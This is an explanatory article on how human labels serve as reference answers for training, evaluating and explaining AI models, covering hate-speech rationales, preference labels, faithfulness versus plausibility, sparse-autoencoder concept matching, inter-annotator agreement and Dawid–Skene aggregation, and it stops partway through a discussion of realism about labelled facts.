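# Human labels as the standard of correctness for explaining, training and evaluating AI models

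## What human labels are used to settle

Human labels are judgements that people attach to data, such as that a photograph shows a zebra, that a comment is abusive, or that one chatbot answer is better than another. Researchers who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) models collect large numbers of labels from annotators, who may be crowd workers, experts or fellow researchers. When researchers score a model by checking its answer against a label, they treat the label as correct. This is the item's reference label, which the literature often calls "ground truth" or a "gold label".

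For many items, such as a picture of a zebra, treating a human label as the correct answer is harmless. Difficulties arise when annotators disagree and, less obviously, when researchers use a label to settle a question that the annotator never answered. Someone who marks a comment as abusive has given an opinion about the comment, but researchers may then use that mark to decide whether a model is accurate, or whether an explanation of the model is true.

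### Answer keys, preferences and rationales

Labels are most familiar as an answer key. A model classifies a set of items, and its accuracy is the share of its answers that match the reference labels. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) built such a key for hate speech in *HateXplain*. Three annotators classified each of 20,148 posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority answer became the reference label. Combining several annotators' labels into one is called aggregation, and it does not always work. For 919 posts, the three annotators each chose a different class, and Mathew and colleagues left those posts out of their analysis.

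Human labels can also be wrong. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a model that disagreed with the HateXplain labels on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers with a background in hate speech detection reviewed those 597 posts and found the label questionable in 335, so more than half of the model's apparent errors may have been errors in the labels. This is the judgement of two people against that of the three who labelled each post. The reviewers also looked only at posts where the model and the label differed, so the count leaves out any bad labels that the model matched.

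Chatbots need another sort of label because many requests have no single right answer. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so annotators see two answers and pick the better one. Their choice is called a preference label. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a number that is higher for answers people would probably prefer. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well, so the annotators'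 choices also shape answers that no annotator saw.

In this case the preferred answer was also the true one, since Ramaphosa had replaced Zuma in 2018. But the label records only which text the annotator chose, not whether they knew who was president, liked the longer answer or liked the caution. A reward model could therefore learn to favour accuracy, length or caution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates preference data from the labels in a mathematical dataset for a similar reason, because annotators judge under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the reward model as a proxy and adds that the comparisons can come from other AI models or automatic checkers instead of people.

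Researchers also use labels to score explanations of why a model gave a particular output. A common type of explanation highlights the words in the input that supposedly mattered most. To score the highlights, researchers compare them with a rationale, which is the part of the input, or the written reason, that a person gives as grounds for a label. HateXplain contains rationales too. Annotators highlighted the words that could justify a post's label, averaging between five and six words per post, while posts average about 23 words. Mathew and colleagues then averaged the highlights into what they called "ground truth attention". Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) likewise write in their survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, that these highlights could serve as "ground-truth explanations". Mathew and colleagues could not always get the original annotators back to highlight the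 posts, so some of the rationales are one person's reasons for a label that other people chose.

When an explanation is about properties rather than words, researchers use concept labels, which are human marks that a named property, such as "striped", is present in an input. If the explanation is that a model called a photograph a zebra because of the stripes, a concept label can confirm that there were stripes. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists this test in its online catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations. The test measures how accurately the explanation identifies the concepts in an image, but not whether the model used them.

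### One comment, five annotators and a model

Suppose a model that moderates chat in an online game flags the comment "You are sick at this game". Three of five annotators call the comment abusive, and those three highlight the word "sick". The model, however, relied on "You are", because many of the insults in its training data began that way. Removing "You are" from the comment removes the flag, but removing "sick" does not.

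The correct answer depends on the question being asked. One question is what the comment itself meant. In gaming slang "sick" can mean extremely good, so the writer may have been paying a compliment, but after a lost match the same words could be a jeer. Facts about the writer, the recipient and the platform's rules bear on which it was. A vote of three to two is some evidence about those facts, though weak evidence if the three did not know the slang.

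The labels are a much better record of the annotators' judgments. Three people judged the comment abusive and pointed to the word "sick", while two did not judge it abusive. This is true even if the writer meant the comment as praise.

The annotators never saw the model's workings, so their annotations provide no information about it. Their labels and highlights would have been the same if the model had relied on "sick" or on the length of the message.

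A label may be used to settle three questions: what is true of the world, what people judge, and what the model computed. It can be right on one of them and leave another open. The answer key to an arithmetic test is right about numbers but doesn't show what most people would have answered. The PRISM label was right about what an annotator preferred, and it also points to the true president only by luck. The 335 doubtful labels in HateXplain may accurately record votes and still put posts in the wrong class.

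A rationale is limited evidence even about the person who gives it. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) draws on findings from cognitive science that people may lack direct access to what shaped their judgements, and that they can give convincing reasons for their choices even when an experimenter has secretly switched the outcomes. The three annotators gave "sick" as their reason, but the bluntness of "You are" may also have influenced them, and they may have chosen "sick" because it was easier to quote.

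### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility and faithfulness are standard terms in research on explanations of AI models. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. (NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.) An explanation can have either property without the other.

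Suppose two tools explain why the moderation model flagged the comment, one by highlighting "sick" and the other by highlighting "You are". The "sick" tool gets a perfect score against the annotators' rationale and the "You are" tool gets zero, but the "You are" tool scores higher when they are judged on what drove the flag. A moderator who believed the "sick" explanation might add an exception for gaming slang, but the model would still flag friendly comments that begin with "You are". Jacovi and Goldberg give a more serious example, in which a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

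They conclude that neither human judgements of an explanation's quality nor human gold labels should play any part in testing its faithfulness. If people understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation, they would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can supply reference labels for faithfulness. Gold labels add a further bias because they show what the model should have done, while an explanation has to work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. If "You are sick at this game" was a compliment, the flag was a mistake, and no human reason for the right answer will describe how the model arrived at the wrong one. This argues against judging faithfulness by eye, but researchers can and do test it by experimenting on the model, for example by deleting words and watching how the output changes.

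Later work has mostly kept the distinction. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) uses agreement with human highlights as a proxy for plausibility, and notes that faithfulness can only be tested indirectly because there is no observable ground truth for a model's reasoning. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties in hate speech models, comparing two ways of training a model with human rationales on an English and a Portuguese dataset. On both datasets, the method that pushes the model's attention directly towards the words people highlighted gave more plausible highlights. The other method did better on both in a graded test of faithfulness, which disturbs words in proportion to their supposed importance, but cruder tests that delete words outright mostly favoured the first method. A good plausibility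 score therefore did not guarantee a good faithfulness score. The data also include a real example similar to the gaming comment, a post about immigration that two annotators called hate speech and one called merely offensive. Each annotator highlighted a different set of words.

An explanation that looks odd is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, points out that a person who sees an unexpected explanation cannot tell whether the explanation method has failed or the model is flawed. A moderator who sees "You are" highlighted might well discard the tool as broken, even though it has found a real fault in the model.

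Researchers can get closer to a known answer by building the data themselves. They might plant a trigger in some inputs, or generate images in which only an object's shape determines the label, so that each answer has only one valid reason. According to DFKI's catalogue, such data test fidelity (roughly, faithfulness), while human annotations test plausibility. Researchers still have to assume that a model that predicts accurately does so for the intended reason.

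### Looking inside the model

Deleting words treats the model as a sealed box. Another line of research opens it, and human labels turn up there as well.

A neural network processes an input layer by layer, computing long lists of numbers called activations. The moderation model's activations for "You are sick at this game" differ slightly from its activations for "You are great at this game".

A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that researchers try to describe in words, such as "an insult is present". The idea is that a network represents a meaningful concept as a direction in its activation space, and that the further the activations lie along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present.

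*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) defines probes as small classifiers trained on the activations of a larger model, which is left unchanged. In the simplest case, the probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the list of activations, W and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, g turns the result into a prediction, and ŷ is the predicted label. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, stresses that probing alone does not show whether the model depends on that information. A probe trained on human labels for "contains an insulting word" might respond strongly to the gaming comment even though "You are" caused the flag.

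Training a sparse autoencoder requires no labels. It is a second network that learns to approximate each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a very large learned set: x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …. Here x is the activations, b is a constant, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is how active that feature is, which is zero for nearly all of them. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats such a network as a set of linear probes without known labels. After training, someone names a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

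Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. To justify naming a feature after a concept, they wanted evidence that the concept is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and that changing the feature's activity changes the model's output in a fitting way. Concept labels can support the first claim. Here another model, Claude 3 Opus, replaced the human annotator and rated how well the text matched the concept from 0 to 3. To test the second claim, the researchers had to change the feature's activity and observe what the model wrote. Even with both kinds of evidence, they say they lack rigorous methods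 for checking whether their features faithfully capture the model's computations.

### Five views of what counts as correct

Researchers define correctness in five main ways. Some count an answer or explanation as correct when it matches the label that suitable annotators agree on. Others treat labels as evidence, often good but sometimes mistaken, about a fact that does not depend on the annotators. A third view includes disagreement in the standard, so the three-to-two split would itself be the reference for the gaming comment. The other two concern explanations of models. One counts an explanation as correct if a person who has it can predict what the model will do with new inputs, a property known as simulatability. The other is stricter and requires the explanation to identify the causes inside the model that produced the output.

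## The view that agreed human labels are the standard

The first view counts an explanation as correct when it matches the labels that suitable annotators agree on. People use explanations to make decisions. A moderator deciding whether to lift a ban, or a radiologist deciding whether to believe a diagnosis, can do little with the fact that unit 1,407 of a network was active. They need explanations in terms they already use, such as "insult" or "enlarged heart", and the community that uses those terms is the best authority on what they cover.

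People can also check each other's use of human concepts. Anyone can look at a photograph of a bird and see whether its breast is striped, and a second annotator can catch the first one's mistake. A researcher's impression that a heat map looks about right can't be checked this way. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to sparse autoencoders. Training does not guarantee that their features will match concepts people find meaningful, so someone has to test whether they do. The paper treats human judgement as the gold standard for that test, and uses existing concept labels as a cheaper substitute for asking people again about each network.

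Agreed labels also make methods comparable. For years, researchers tested their explanation methods for text on different datasets with different measures, so nobody could tell which method was better. In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) put seven datasets with human rationales into one format, including film reviews, reports of medical trials and questions about Wikipedia passages. They modeled ERASER on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two shared benchmarks that had sped up work on language understanding.

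Defenders of this view can accept Jacovi and Goldberg's point that annotators know nothing about a model's workings, because their own claim is about what explanations are for. They hold that an explanation fails its readers if none of them would recognise the reasons it gives, however well it describes the network.

### Scoring highlighted words

Suppose annotators highlight the third to seventh tokens of a comment, and an explanation highlights the fourth to eighth. The two highlights share four tokens and together cover six, so their intersection over union (the shared tokens divided by all the tokens that either one marked) is 4/6, or about 0.67. ERASER counts a highlighted stretch as a match if this number is above 0.5, so the explanation passes even though it is off by one token at each end. DeYoung and colleagues thought requiring an exact match would be too harsh.

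The other common score, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the explanation's tokens that the annotators also marked, here 4/5. Recall is the share of the annotators' tokens that the explanation includes, also 4/5. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.8.

The same highlights therefore score 0.67 or 0.8 depending on the formula. F1 also penalizes explanations less for marking too many tokens. An explanation that marked ten tokens, including all five of the annotators', would have an intersection over union of 0.5, just missing the ERASER threshold, but an F1 of 0.67. For methods that score every token instead of picking a few, DeYoung and colleagues lower a cut-off step by step and record precision and recall at each step. A method does better on this measure when it ranks the annotators' tokens above the rest.

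All of these scores depend on the annotators having marked everything relevant, but annotators often stop once they have marked enough to justify the label. Someone explaining why a film review is negative may highlight one damning sentence and skip another, and an explanation that includes both then gets a lower precision score. To address this, DeYoung and colleagues paid for exhaustive rationales on parts of three datasets. They also declined to treat any one score as the main one, and preferred the name "results board" to "leaderboard".

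### Matching features to concepts

Concept labels allow a similar comparison inside the network. An early example is Network Dissection, a method for image models that David Bau and colleagues published in 2017. As *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the method uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have labelled concepts pixel by pixel. It turns the activations of a neuron (a single unit of the network) into a map of "on" and "off" areas, then computes the intersection over union between the "on" areas and the labelled areas for each concept. The concept with the best overlap becomes the neuron's description.

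The method can only find concepts that are in the collection. When Oikarinen and colleagues compared ways of describing neurons near the output of two image classifiers, the methods that relied on Broden did rather badly. The researchers think this is because Broden lacks the labels needed to describe those neurons, such as animal species.

Klotz and colleagues apply the approach to sparse autoencoders, using labels for whole images instead of individual pixels. Their two datasets are CUB, which has photographs of birds labelled for 312 attributes, such as throat colour or bill shape, and COCO, which has everyday scenes labelled for 80 kinds of object. They represent each feature as a list with a one for every image in which it is active at all and a zero for every other image. For each concept, they compute F1 between its labels and each feature's list, and match the concept to the feature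 with the highest score.

A single feature often doesn't match a label well, because an autoencoder may split a concept across several features. "Striped belly" might become one feature for stripes and another for the belly region, neither of which matches the label well alone. Klotz and colleagues therefore build small groups of features. They pick the feature that best fits the labelled images, set aside the images it accounts for, and repeat with the remaining images until another feature no longer improves F1. An image counts as having the concept if any feature in the group is active. They recommend choosing features with a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, since other features in the group can make up for low recall. Groups of up to three features matched the labels better than single features did for all four types of autoencoder they tried.

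An autoencoder with thousands of features will match some labels by chance. Even an untrained one, with random weights, matched more labels the more features it had. Klotz and colleagues subtract this chance score before comparing autoencoders of different sizes.

A feature can also match a label because it responds to something that often appears alongside the labelled thing. The best match for "sports ball" in one autoencoder was a feature whose four most activating images were all of tennis, including one with no ball. To catch such cases, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as the same bird with a solid breast and with a spotted one. If the features matched to "spotted" track spots, they should switch on in the spotted picture, and the features matched to "solid" should switch off.

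Their perturbation score, TAPAScore, is the average change in the features for the added attribute minus the average change in the features for the removed one. Suppose that over ten such pairs, the "spotted" group switches on in six and never switches off, for an average change of +0.6, and the "solid" group switches off in five and never switches on, for an average change of −0.5. The score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1, out of a maximum of 2. The maximum is 1 for everyday scenes, where the researchers only removed objects. Adding a car where a table stood would make an absurd picture.

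Both scores passed a basic sanity check. They fell clearly when Klotz and colleagues replaced the trained autoencoders with an untrained one or with random activations, and TAPAScore fell almost to zero. Rival scores that use no concept labels did worse. One barely changed, and another was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones. The check did not include autoencoders trained on random networks, which are harder to tell apart from autoencoders trained on trained networks.

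But the two scores do not always agree. For one common type of autoencoder trained on the bird photographs, label matching kept improving up to 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then dropped sharply. Across all the autoencoders trained on everyday scenes, how well the groups matched the labels was almost unrelated to how they responded to the edits, and for single-feature matches the relation was negative. Klotz and colleagues recommend medium-sized autoencoders as the best compromise, although the effect was milder with a second image model and one type of autoencoder did best on everyday scenes at 2,048 features. These results are awkward for the view that labels are the standard, because a researcher who relied on matching alone would often have picked an autoencoder whose features follow the concepts less well.

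Some of the poor matches came from wrong labels. One of the images that most activated the features for "striped breast" plainly showed stripes but had the wrong label. In other cases the labels were right. Three of the four top images for "orange upperparts" had negative labels because the birds were orange on their undersides, so the features had picked up the colour without its position. Both problems lower the score, and Klotz and colleagues had to look at the images to tell them apart. Scoring against human labels also gives no credit to features with no matching label, though they suspect that some of these represent backgrounds or low-level patterns that the model relies on.

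### Correcting the annotators

Instead of relying on an existing dataset, researchers can write a description of a neuron and pay people to check it. Usually they show raters the images that activate the neuron most and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues object that this measures only recall, the share of those images that the description fits. For example, "animal" fits all the top images of a neuron that responds to mountain goats, but most images of animals don't activate it.

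Their later version of the study, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026), scores a description by the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the described concept over a whole set of images. Raters see a description and 15 images, and select the images that show the concept. Labelling all 50,000 images this way would cost about $600 per description. The researchers reduce the cost by choosing images on which the neuron is unusually active or inactive and for which scores from SigLIP, a model that rates how well a text fits an image, suggest the labels will be informative. They then weight the answers to correct for the biased selection.

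The raters were wrong about 23% of the time. That is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 10 images in 1,000 contain a mountain goat, raters with this error rate will correctly pick about 8 of them, and wrongly pick about 228 of the others. Oikarinen and colleagues correct for this with Bayes' rule, which combines the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to be there:

P(present | ratings) = p(1 − η)ᵃηᵐ⁻ᵃ / [p(1 − η)ᵃηᵐ⁻ᵃ + (1 − p)ηᵃ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵃ]

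Here p is the prior estimate, η is the error rate, m is the number of raters and a is the number who said the concept was present. If two of three raters say yes, a majority vote would record the concept as present. But with a prior of 0.05, the default when there is no better information, the formula gives only a 15% probability that it is present, because many yes answers are false alarms when a concept is rare. If all three say yes, the probability is 66%.

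SigLIP can instead supply a separate prior for each image. With a prior of 50%, the same two-to-one vote gives a probability of 77%. This version was the most accurate in the researchers' tests, and together with the choice of images it cut the cost of a study about 40-fold. They could then check 1,000 descriptions of 200 neurons, produced by five methods, for $2,160. The best method reached an average correlation of only about 0.2, and methods built on large language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that the language-model methods produce overly specific descriptions because they focus on the images that activate a neuron most.

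The correction is hard to reconcile with the idea that agreement is the standard. To find the 23% error rate, the researchers compared the raters' answers with the labels of ImageNet, a large image dataset, which meant treating another set of human labels as correct. In the more accurate version, a model's prediction can also outweigh the raters' vote. A defender would answer that the standard was always the agreement of *suitable* annotators, and that hurried crowd workers give a noisy estimate of it. That seems fair for mountain goats. But the formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently and equally often on every image. If most people mistake an ibex for a goat, three matching mistakes will count as strong evidence, and adding raters will make that evidence look stronger.

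### Agreement as the warrant

If labels are to be the standard, annotators need to give roughly the same ones. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, since two people who label at random will often coincide. Researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, defines as:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Suppose two annotators judge 100 comments. Both call 45 abusive and both call 25 acceptable. Only the first calls another 15 abusive, and only the second calls the remaining 15 abusive. They agree on 70 comments, so Pₒ is 0.70. Each used "abusive" for 60 comments and "acceptable" for 40, so Pₑ is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375, which means their agreement beyond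 chance is a little over a third of the maximum possible.

Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If the two had both called 90 comments acceptable and 2 abusive, and disagreed on the other 8, with each calling 4 of them abusive, they would agree on 92%. But they would be expected to agree on almost 89% by chance, so kappa would drop to 0.29. James notes that researchers have proposed other measures for such lopsided data, and that the usual verbal grades for kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial", have no universally accepted thresholds.

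For the rationales in ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues report kappas from 0.62 to 0.85, which they call substantial or better. These figures make agreement look somewhat better than it was. On three of the datasets the researchers compared each annotator with the majority, which includes that annotator's own marks, and the highest kappa comes from only 24 documents. Crowd workers can agree much less. In the test that Oikarinen and colleagues used to validate their method, crowd workers' agreement was about 0.40 on a version of kappa for more than two raters, while three of the researchers reached 0.77 on images for the same neurons. The view is most convincing for questions on which careful people can agree, such as whether a picture shows a lizard.

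High agreement shows that annotators are consistent but, as James points out, it does not show that they are measuring the right thing. They may agree because their guidelines are too simple or biased, or because time pressure pushes them towards the same quick judgements. Experts with similar training may agree because they share a blind spot. Low agreement can occur because the comment itself is ambiguous, so some researchers record the split in annotators' answers as a "soft label" instead of choosing a single answer.

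Rationales are especially sensitive to instructions. In e-SNLI, one of the ERASER datasets, annotators explained whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. When the answer was "leaves it open", the rules allowed them to highlight words in the second sentence only. For "A man plays guitar on a stage" and "A man plays guitar for a large crowd", they could mark "large crowd" but not "stage". A model that compared the two would score lower if its explanation showed both, and the annotators would agree with one another partly because the designer's rules had made the choice for them.

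Other datasets have different rules. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) collects the instructions given to annotators for many of them. Annotators writing reasons for e-SNLI had to cover everything in the second sentence that was missing from the first if the answer was "implies", but one point was enough for the other two answers. Annotators for a driving dataset had to imagine they were driving instructors.

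Chiang and Lee (2022) tested the effect directly in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*. They ran controlled experiments with crowd workers on two widely used datasets, varying the workers' qualifications and, among good workers, the instructions for the same task. Both variations changed the rationales, and some explanation methods scored better against rationales collected under particular instructions. This weakens the argument from comparability, because although shared labels let everyone compare methods, a method may rank first because of how the instructions were worded. Chiang and Lee ask researchers to publish the full annotation process, which would at least let readers see what the annotators had agreed to do.

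### What a mismatch shows

Even if the labels are careful, complete and undisputed, a mismatch between them and an explanation does not by itself show whether the explanation or the model is at fault, as in the case of the moderator who sees "You are" highlighted.

Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023), in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth*, show how much the model matters. They trained a network to detect lung and heart conditions in chest X-rays and explained it with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the areas that supposedly mattered. Radiologists had outlined the relevant area in each image. The researchers then trained the network further in two ways, once rewarding heat maps inside the outlines and once rewarding heat maps outside them, without changing the explanation method.

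The table shows the results for two conditions. AUC is the chance that the model scores a random image with the condition above a random one without it. The hit rate is the share of images in which the hottest point of the heat map falls inside the radiologists' outline.

| Model | AUC, collapsed lung tissue | Hit rate | AUC, widened central chest | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
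| Trained towards the outlines | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Trained away from the outlines | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

Grad-CAM would seem excellent at finding a widened central chest if tested on the second model, and useless if tested on the third. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that such tests mainly measure the quality of the model. Their experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, that the tests measure the model and the explanation method together. They trained the heat maps directly, so the third model's hit rate of zero could mean that it learned to use other parts of the image, or that it still uses the central chest as before and Grad-CAM draws a misleading map.

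One reply is to score explanations only where the model's prediction is correct. This answers Jacovi and Goldberg's objection about wrong predictions, but it doesn't help when a model is right for odd reasons. The moderation model that reacts to "You are" will correctly flag "You are pathetic", and an accurate explanation will still leave out "pathetic", the word that annotators highlight. In the X-ray experiment, the three models were about equally accurate, so excluding their mistakes would probably not close a gap between 0.93 and zero. Scoring only correct predictions also leaves out the wrong ones, which are often the ones people most want explained.

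Adding perturbation tests helps show whether a mismatch with the human labels comes from the explanation or from the model. ERASER already has one, which DeYoung and colleagues call comprehensiveness. It is the model's probability for its answer on the full text, minus its probability for the same answer after the highlighted words are removed. Suppose the moderation model gives "You are sick at this game" a 0.90 probability of being abusive. Removing "sick" lowers the probability to 0.88, so an explanation that highlights "sick" scores 0.02. Removing "You are" lowers it to 0.30, so the explanation that highlights those words scores 0.60. The "You are" explanation therefore described the model fairly well, and the mismatch comes from the model.

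The deletions, not the labels, showed which explanation was true of the model. The rationale showed that the model's reason was not one people would accept. A moderator needs to know both, and human labels are a sensible standard for the second. But they cannot be the whole standard of correctness for an explanation if a test that doesn't use them can overturn a judgment based on them.

The perturbation test for features supports a narrower conclusion. Klotz and colleagues edit a picture and watch whether the matched features respond, so a high TAPAScore is good evidence that the features track spots or stripes, but no evidence that the model uses them to name the bird. As a next step, the researchers suggest changing the features themselves and watching a classifier's predictions. Their test also still needs people, because the labels determine which features to watch and human reviewers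 had to check the edited pictures. The reviewers rejected 903 of the 2,504 everyday scenes in which an automatic classifier had found nothing wrong, mostly because part of the object was still there.

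## The view that labels are evidence about an independent fact

On this view, a label is evidence about a fact that does not depend on the raters, just as a reading from an imperfect thermometer is evidence about the temperature. If three raters label a photograph of an ibex "mountain goat", it is still a photograph of an ibex. Labels are usually worth having, but they can be wrong, and they can be corrected with better evidence.

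This view explains several common research practices. Researchers ask more than one annotator about an item because any of them may be mistaken, and they give experts more weight than novices because experts are right more often. A pathologist who has examined the tissue can overrule a radiologist who has only seen the scan. Oikarinen and colleagues corrected their raters' answers to bring them closer to what was in the pictures.

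Even senior annotators make mistakes. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, describe the gold standards used for training as "often biased and almost always noisy". Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that a senior clinician never errs, because this biases the error rates estimated for everyone else. Suppose a senior and a junior doctor each get 90% of yes-or-no diagnoses right, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so they agree on 82% of cases. A study that used the senior doctor's diagnoses as the answer key would report that the junior doctor was 82% accurate.

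### Estimating the answers and the errors together

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to weight annotators of medical records by their accuracy without an answer key. Their data, which Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) reanalyse in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, came from a small group of anaesthetists who rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. Nobody knew the correct ratings, but one anaesthetist rated every patient three times, several weeks apart.

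The model has two kinds of unknown besides the answers themselves. One is how common each answer is. The other is a table for each annotator, known as a confusion matrix, with the probability of each label given each true answer. The table can describe someone who often misses abuse but rarely raises a false alarm. The procedure then goes as follows:

1. Make a first guess at each item's answer, for example from the share of annotators who chose each label.
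2. Use the guesses to estimate how common each answer is and how often each annotator errs. An item that is 70% likely to be abusive counts as 0.7 of an abusive item and 0.3 of an acceptable one.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

P(z = k | labels) = πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yⱼ | k) / Σₘ πₘ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yⱼ | m)

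Here z is the item's hidden answer, πₖ is the share of items whose answer is k, yⱼ is annotator j's label, and θⱼ(yⱼ | k) is the probability that annotator j gives that label when the answer is k. ∏ means multiplying over all annotators, and Σ means adding over all possible answers.

A procedure without access to correct answers can estimate annotators' error rates from how often each pair of annotators agrees. For example, three annotators might answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, whichever answer is true. The first would agree with each of the others on 58% of items (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), while the two weaker annotators would agree with each other on only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

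Someone who knew only these agreement rates could calculate the annotators' accuracies. Let c be twice an annotator's accuracy minus 1, so that c is 0 for an annotator who guesses at random and 1 for one who is always right. For any two annotators, the product of their c values equals twice their agreement rate minus 1. So c₁c₂ and c₁c₃ are both 0.16, and c₂c₃ is 0.04. Then c₁² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and the first annotator's accuracy is 90%.

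But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64, and it would mean that all three annotators are wrong more often than right. The agreement rates can't rule this out, so the analyst has to assume that annotators generally do better than chance. Pullin and colleagues' software starts from a weak assumption of about 60% accuracy.

Two annotators provide only one agreement rate, which is not enough to estimate each annotator's accuracy. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the method to labels from two language models and anchors it with 400 human annotations.

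### Overruling the majority, and being misled by copies

Suppose the 90% annotator says yes to a new item and the two 60% annotators say no. Yes and no were equally likely beforehand, so the prior odds are 1. The first annotator's yes is nine times as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no (0.9/0.1). Each no is two-thirds as likely if the answer is yes as if it is no (0.4/0.6). The odds of yes are therefore 1 × 9 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 4, a probability of 80%, although the majority says no.

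Multiplying like this is valid only if the annotators err independently, meaning that once the true answer is known, one annotator's mistake provides no information about another's. If the two weaker annotators both copied their answers from a website that is right 60% of the time, their two "no" answers are a single piece of evidence, and the odds of "yes" are 9 × 2/3 = 6, a probability of about 86%. The difference is small with two copyists, but with six the formula would give odds of 9 × (2/3)⁶, or about 0.8, making "no" the more likely answer, while the correct odds would still be 6.

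Copying does more damage when the accuracies are also unknown. The two copyists agree on every item, so c₂c₃ becomes 1, and the same arithmetic estimates the copyists' accuracy at 100% and the best annotator's at 58%. This reverses their ranking, and nothing in the agreement rates reveals the error.

Annotators can also make the same mistakes without copying, because some items are hard for everyone. Han and colleagues therefore add each item's difficulty to the model, along with how easy it is to guess. Language models that grade other models' answers may share prompts or ways of failing, so *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between their votes directly.

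The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that the hidden answer is one of a fixed set of classes. If the answer is really a matter of degree, such as how good an essay is, the model is the wrong one, and *AGORA* (2026) derives a lower bound on its error. These limits are serious, but they are limits of one model. Someone who believes in independent facts can accept all of these limits and look for a better model of how labels relate to those facts.

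### Tracking a fact or making it so

A harder problem is that the procedure will infer a hidden answer from any set of labels, including labels for which jokes are funny. It would assign a high error rate to an annotator with an unusual sense of humour. Pullin and colleagues say the aim is to estimate the true class to the extent that there is a meaningful one. Han and colleagues call what they infer "consensus categories". Calling the inferred answer the truth requires a separate reason to think that there was something for the annotators to get right.

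In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. The philosopher Crispin Wright used this contrast in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) to distinguish subjects where good judgements track the facts from subjects where they help determine them. In the 3:16 interview *Truth, Objectivity, Meaning and Realism*, Wright describes realism about a subject as the view that statements about it represent something, accurately or inaccurately, and that what they represent does not depend on quirks of human thought or feeling.

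Labelling tumours is a clear case of tracking. When all goes well, radiologists call a shadow on a scan a tumour because it is one. The tumour would have been there even if nobody had looked, and tumours can exist that are too small for any scanner to detect.

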